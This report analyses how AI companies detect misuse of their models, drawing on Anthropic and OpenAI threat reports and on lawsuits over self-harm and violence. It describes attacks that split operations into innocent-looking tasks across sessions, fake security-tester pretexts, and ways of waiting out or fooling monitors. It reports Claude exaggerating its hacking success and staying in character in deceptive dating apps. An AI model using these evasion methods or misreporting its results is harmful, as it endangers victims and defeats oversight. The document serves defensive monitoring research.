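The guidance lists harms to look for and also tells the model to flag anything else clearly harmful. As a result, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not cover. A classifier trained only on the listed harms could easily have missed them. These attempts are close to a damage signal, since the user was trying to assemble the means of doing harm. But this is a single example, and the early traffic contained few difficult cases. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse Anthropic had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

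Anthropic has a related system called Clio, which summarizes interactions and groups them across many users. Clio could reveal that a new type of scam is becoming common, while hierarchical summarization could identify a particular user running one.

### A spying campaign divided into routine tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by GTG-1002, the company's name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

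This was a decomposition attack on real targets. The attackers' software divided each operation into technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. It also kept track of the attack and combined the results of different sessions, so no copy had to be given the overall purpose. The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, which gave each task an innocent explanation.

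| Task for Claude | What it could look like alone | What it did in the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| List the services on an organisation's network | The start of an authorised security test | Showed the attackers where to look for weaknesses |
| Write code that exploits a weakness, and test it | Proof for a client that the weakness is real | Got the attackers into the network |
| Try passwords on internal systems | A check of which accounts can reach what | Let the attackers move to more systems |
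| Search a database and sort the results | Routine data analysis | Picked out information worth stealing |

Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the work without human help. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking in.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and explains only that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". The company spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It does not say when the campaign started, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and get into a network. In another, it took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents. A monitor that reviewed each account once a day could therefore be too late.

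The word "sustained" suggests that evidence built up over many requests, but it doesn't indicate what kind. At times Claude performed several operations per second, far more than a person could direct by hand, so an anomaly detector might have detected the pace. A hacking classifier might also have flagged enough requests to attract attention. Anthropic cites the pace as proof that Claude was working autonomously, but doesn't say that it triggered the alarm.

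The traffic contained plenty of evidence of damage, including stolen passwords, a new hidden account on a victim's system, and Claude's own notes on what it had taken. Some of this evidence was false, because Claude often exaggerated its success and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. A monitor should therefore give more weight to tool results, such as a record of a successful login, than to the agent's description of them. Even those results would not prove misuse, because an authorised tester also logs in with passwords found during the test.

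### What raised the alarm in later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It attributes the discovery of most of them only to "internal detections" or "internal investigations", but is more specific about a few.

In May 2026, a classifier for dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further because researchers who appeared to be civilians planned to do the work at a military institute. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer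 it.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The operator then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, which the operator had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later documents from the chikungunya project. These emphasised that the changes to the virus made it lose functions, although the original proposal was about gaining them.

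On 11 September 2025, several news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Independent newsrooms seldom do this unless they are reprinting the same agency report. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to produce articles in about 20 languages. The near-simultaneous publication was an anomaly on the public web, but a request to rewrite a news story looks ordinary in Claude's own traffic.

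At least eleven weeks seem to have passed between this sign and the ban, since the 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted in or after December 2025. The delay probably did little harm, because most of the articles had almost no real readers.

Anthropic has found some misuse through outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted it to an influence operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking user had Claude write material with pro-Russian talking points for a local radio station, which broadcast such content every day. Most of the material looked like an ordinary local journalist's work. In another case, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a user in Kenya who was producing political tweets in batches of 50 and wanted them to look spontaneous.

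**Damage.** Anthropic does not name a damage signal as the trigger in any of its cases, although some of the "internal detections" may have used one. The traffic did sometimes contain signs of harm. A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real users. The apps advertised that everyone on them was human. Claude's instructions resembled ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed that the company was deceiving people for money. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character. A monitor that read this reasoning might have found evidence that was not in the conversations themselves.

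### Decomposition outside the laboratory

The closest real parallel to the phishing-kit example is an Iranian user who built tools for spying on people inside Iran. The user worked through free accounts in 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the user also split projects into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked less consistently when these tasks came in later, smaller sessions. One of the products was a fake login page for an antivirus program. It sent the passwords people typed to the messaging service Telegram.

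This is consistent with Isak and Dressman's experiment, in which attackers succeeded more often when each part of a task went to a fresh session. It also shows why linking accounts matters, since a separate inventory for each of the 16 organisations might have contained only part of the kit.

A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets also split its requests across sessions and hid what the software was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, and when the test apparently failed, it returned to Claude within hours to find out why. A question about a failed flight test is strong evidence that someone has assembled a weapon, but this evidence came after the group had built both the rocket and simulation software that would work without Claude.

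Misuse by a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods was harder to recognise from individual requests. The buyer asked for price quotations, supplier searches and tender documents, which are all normal office work. The evidence of wrongdoing was in briefings that Claude helped write for the buyer's director, which openly described how to get around European trade controls. In this case, one of those briefings would have been better evidence of misuse than a long history of supplier searches.

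After many of these investigations, Anthropic builds new detections from the habits of the people it has banned. These detections are signatures, so they may stop working when those people change their methods. A Russian espionage group in the same report had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. An attacker could try something similar against an AI company's monitor, although each failed attempt would risk another ban.

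### A refused request and a later status report

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for a plan for a covert online campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later returned to have it edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports also described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models.

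OpenAI banned the account and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics in the status reports. Editing a status report is an ordinary task, but these reports were evidence of harm already under way, a damage signal that the user had brought into the conversation.

The refused request was useful evidence too, because it showed that the user had wanted to plan one of these campaigns.

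Banning the account could not end an operation that already used other models. OpenAI may also have lost a source of information about the operation, which is a disadvantage of quick bans.

### The misuse that nobody found

Nobody can calculate recall from these reports, because they don't measure how much misuse the companies missed. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is much larger, but it also includes only people who were caught, and they may have been less careful than those who weren't.

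Outside tips offer a rough way to estimate what a monitor misses. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's leads come from its detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. If outsiders independently discovered 20 operations and the company had already flagged 12, its recall on operations of that type would be about 60%. The report does not give the numbers needed for this calculation. The estimate would apply mainly to misuse that outsiders can see, such as propaganda, and not to someone quietly designing a toxin.

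A company can also examine a group of users whether or not a classifier has flagged them. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. A search like this can find work that the classifiers allowed, but only if the company has linked the accounts to those institutions.

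The reports contain just as little information about false positives, because they describe cases that investigators chose to pursue and publish. Even some of those cases remain uncertain. Anthropic does not claim that the biologists in its report intended harm, and withheld their names partly for that reason.

The companies also have difficulty measuring the damage. OpenAI describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not verify. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the consultant ended Claude's part in the design, but the system runs on local computers with local AI models, so it can continue without Claude.

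Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. Counting the triggers in the report would therefore not show which kind of monitoring catches the most misuse.

### Monitoring with data that the customer keeps

The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of its requests. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and related organisations using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use an AI model. Because the keys were stolen, the activist's requests were mixed in with those of the rightful owners.

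In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the arrangement mentioned earlier in which business customers review the flags themselves, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The records stay in the customer's own cloud account, with encryption keys and access rules under the customer's control. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of these records for attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials.

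Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in late November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes it as a way to spot misuse spread across many requests. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, so Anthropic presumably could not compare their sessions.

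Sending flags to the customer makes sense when someone has stolen the customer's key. The customer knows what its staff and programs normally do, so it can tell an intruder from a new project more easily than Anthropic can. It also has a strong reason to act, because the thief is spending its money and may be inside its network.

The arrangement works much less well if the customer is the attacker or sells access to one, because the flag would then go to the wrong person. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, which should reduce this risk, but the announcement does not cover what happens if a customer ignores a flag. This concern is realistic because users of the chikungunya platform kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention after the bans.

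An attack can also involve several customers. One criminal group in the September 2026 report attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using similar techniques each time. Anthropic has not said whether the new system can connect activity across different customers' accounts when their records are in separate clouds.

Anthropic has not published the system's detection rates or false-positive rates. The announcement also does not give the length of the rolling window, so outsiders cannot tell how long an attacker would have to wait between steps to escape detection.

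## Warnings of violence and self-harm in consumer chat

Some people tell ChatGPT directly that they want to hurt someone or have hurt themselves. A photograph of an injury is among the clearest damage signals a conversation can contain. In two cases that led to lawsuits against OpenAI, its systems reportedly detected warnings, and the disputes are largely about what the company should have done next.

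### The account banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

OpenAI confirmed this in a letter to the Canadian government. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

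The letter does not describe the conversations. *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* (Particle.news) summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on company sources, that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to notify the police.

Other claims are still disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that staff recommended alerting the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies this. In September 2026 an American journalist published what he described as some of the attacker's chats. According to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the alleged exchanges include a vivid description of how effective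 a shotgun would be in a classroom. If they are genuine and came from the banned account, the reviewers had evidence of a type of target as well as an interest in violence.

The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public. The ban therefore did not end the attacker's access to ChatGPT, and it may have falsely reassured the company that it had dealt with the risk.

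The "imminent" requirement is hard to apply when a warning may appear months before an attack. This attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a perfect reading of the chats in June 2025 might not have shown that violence was about to happen. A referral would have given the police those eight months to look into the case, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the attack.

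O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today.

The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before 26 February 2026, so it probably began before the attack. The letter does not mention OpenAI re-examining accounts it had banned under the old criteria. Checking those accounts against the new criteria would have been sensible, since the company had already identified their users as possible risks.

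OpenAI also promised Canada a direct contact for its police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of its automated thresholds. British Columbia sued the company in California in September 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's claims that OpenAI failed to warn the police and did not deliver the promised reforms.

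### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see warning signs, and offered to draft a suicide note.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of which scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The complaint says that this monitoring never stopped a conversation.

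How OpenAI combined these scores would have made a large difference. According to the complaint, Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so his total use and the number of flagged messages grew by roughly similar factors. A monitor that counted flags would have shown a steep rise, while one that measured the flagged share of his messages might have shown little change. An attacker can create the same dilution deliberately by adding harmless filler, but Adam's heavy use could have created it without any attempt to hide anything.

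The complaint alleges that in March and April Adam uploaded photographs of injuries, which the system recognised. On the day he died, he uploaded a photograph of the means he was about to use, and the moderation tool allegedly scored it at 0% for self-harm. If so, an image that would have alarmed anyone who knew his history received the lowest possible score when assessed without it.

The complaint cites OpenAI's claim that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure is a poor measure of how many warnings the tool misses. If one message in 500 concerned self-harm, a tool that never flagged anything would also be 99.8% accurate.

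OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also says there that he told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it, and that he had asked people for help and been ignored. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

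In a passage of its filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also attributes the harm partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. It points out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. Whatever the argument's legal merits, "misuse" is an awkward word here because the user was also the person in danger, and banning him for breaking the terms would not have made him safer.

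No court has decided which account is right. California has coordinated the case with similar ones. Swift (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, that there were about two dozen suits and that the number could soon double.

### A signal without an agreed response

OpenAI argues in the Raine case that ChatGPT responded appropriately by recommending help more than 100 times, which implies that it often detected the danger. The family argues that a reasonable system would also have alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family is suing for age verification, parental controls, and the automatic ending of conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm.

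In the Tumbler Ridge case, the automated flag led to a human review and a ban, and the dispute is about the lack of a referral. Better recall would not have settled that dispute, although the alleged 0% score and the undiscovered second account show that detection also had gaps.

OpenAI has treated threats to others differently from self-harm. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* reports that in August 2025 the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's April 2026 policy provides for police referrals when other people are at risk. For self-harm, it relies on the chatbot's replies, crisis services and, in some cases, people the user knows.

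Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's. If automated systems and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents, but it does not show them the conversations. In April 2026, the company was also preparing a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to receive such notifications. These intermediate responses are useful, but they work only if someone has set them up beforehand.

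### Risk tracked across conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The amended complaint cites company test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in a later test with several turns.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes announced in May. The company trained ChatGPT to interpret requests in light of warning signs from earlier in the conversation. It also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that may be relevant to a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. A specially trained model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Isak and Dressman had similarly suggested that Magnet's method could track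 a user's state as well as the parts of an attack.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to be difficult:

| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These figures measure how much more often the model gave the intended safe response. The announcement does not give the rates before or after the changes. Because the new rate cannot exceed 100%, a 52% improvement means the model previously responded as intended in at most about 66% of the tests if the increase is relative, or 48% if it is in percentage points. The tests were deliberately hard, so neither limit applies to ordinary conversations.

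The announcement also gives no false-positive rate. It reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, which is some evidence that the summaries do not disrupt ordinary use. This result does not show how often ChatGPT becomes unnecessarily cautious with someone who is discussing a past crisis or writing a novel. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes, and one mistaken summary could affect several later conversations.

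These changes affect how ChatGPT replies. The announcement does not say that a summary can trigger a human review, a message to a parent or a police referral, so those decisions may stay the same even with a better record of the risk.

### Judging the path of a conversation

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (JMIR Mental Health, April 2026), Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that researchers should change how they test chatbots, because most safety tests grade a single reply, often after a scripted exchange of only a few turns. Harmful conversations may continue for hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Some users develop delusions or become suicidal, while others lose sleep or withdraw from people even though the chatbot writes nothing plainly unsafe.

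Morrin and colleagues want tests to assess each dialogue as a whole, recording when the first warning sign appears, how the chatbot's replies change, and whether its attempts to help continue. One benchmark, Psychosis-bench, uses 12-turn conversations. At each stage, a language model scores whether the chatbot challenges or reinforces a delusion, whether it enables harm, and whether it offers a safety intervention. Morrin and colleagues recommend checking short tests like this against much longer conversations, since a model that does well for 12 turns may do badly after 200.

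Monitors could reduce both false alarms and misses by tracking the direction of a conversation instead of judging each message separately. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* gives the example of someone who says that self-harm is the only way to stop their thoughts, then gradually begins to consider alternatives. A filter that judges each message might raise an alarm even though the conversation is helping. Another conversation might move from small talk to increasingly detailed discussion of self-harm methods without any one message crossing the filter's threshold.

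But Morrin and colleagues also warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people may write similar things in very different states, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. A longer transcript gives a monitor more evidence but does not remove this limit. They therefore propose measuring what happens to people after a conversation, including their sleep, their behaviour and how certain they feel about their beliefs. With consent, researchers could also link donated transcripts to health records. Their paper is a research agenda, so it gives no error rates for a monitor that would decide whom to help or report.

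### The risks of intervening more readily

False reports are the most obvious risk, because even a small false-positive rate produces many of them when real threats are rare. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If OpenAI wrongly referred one in 100,000 of them to the police each week, that would be about 9,000 false reports. Officers would have less time for real threats, and they would question some innocent people about short stories or angry jokes.

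This objection is weaker for an account like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case. By the time a dozen employees are debating a referral, automated systems and reviewers have excluded nearly all innocent users, so the share of real threats should be much higher than in ordinary traffic. To set a sensible threshold for referrals, OpenAI would need to know how many accounts reach that stage and how often its referrals prove justified. The company promised Canada it would work on transparency about its reports to the police, and these would be the most useful figures to publish.

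Privacy is a separate concern, because even a correct report discloses a private conversation. When the police ask for a user's data, OpenAI (2025) requires a valid legal demand, such as a subpoena or search warrant, that specifies the records sought. A report that the company volunteers needs no such demand. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by CGTN (2026), defended the earlier threshold as balancing privacy with public safety and avoiding the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals.

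People may also stop talking about suicidal thoughts if they expect to be reported or suddenly refused. Morrin and colleagues warn that interventions that seem intrusive or rigid may drive users away. They also question ending conversations abruptly, one of the remedies the Raines seek. Ending psychotherapy too early is associated with worse outcomes, and research on crisis lines suggests that callers often improve while they remain in contact. Morrin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence does not prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

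That evidence also gives little support for letting a conversation continue unchanged, because a crisis line keeps a caller talking to someone who is trying to help. A chatbot could stop giving dangerous information but keep talking while it tries to connect the user with a person. This response would do little harm if the alarm were false, so OpenAI could use it at a much lower threshold than a police referral. But it would depend on the chatbot still responding safely after hundreds of messages, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in conversations that long.
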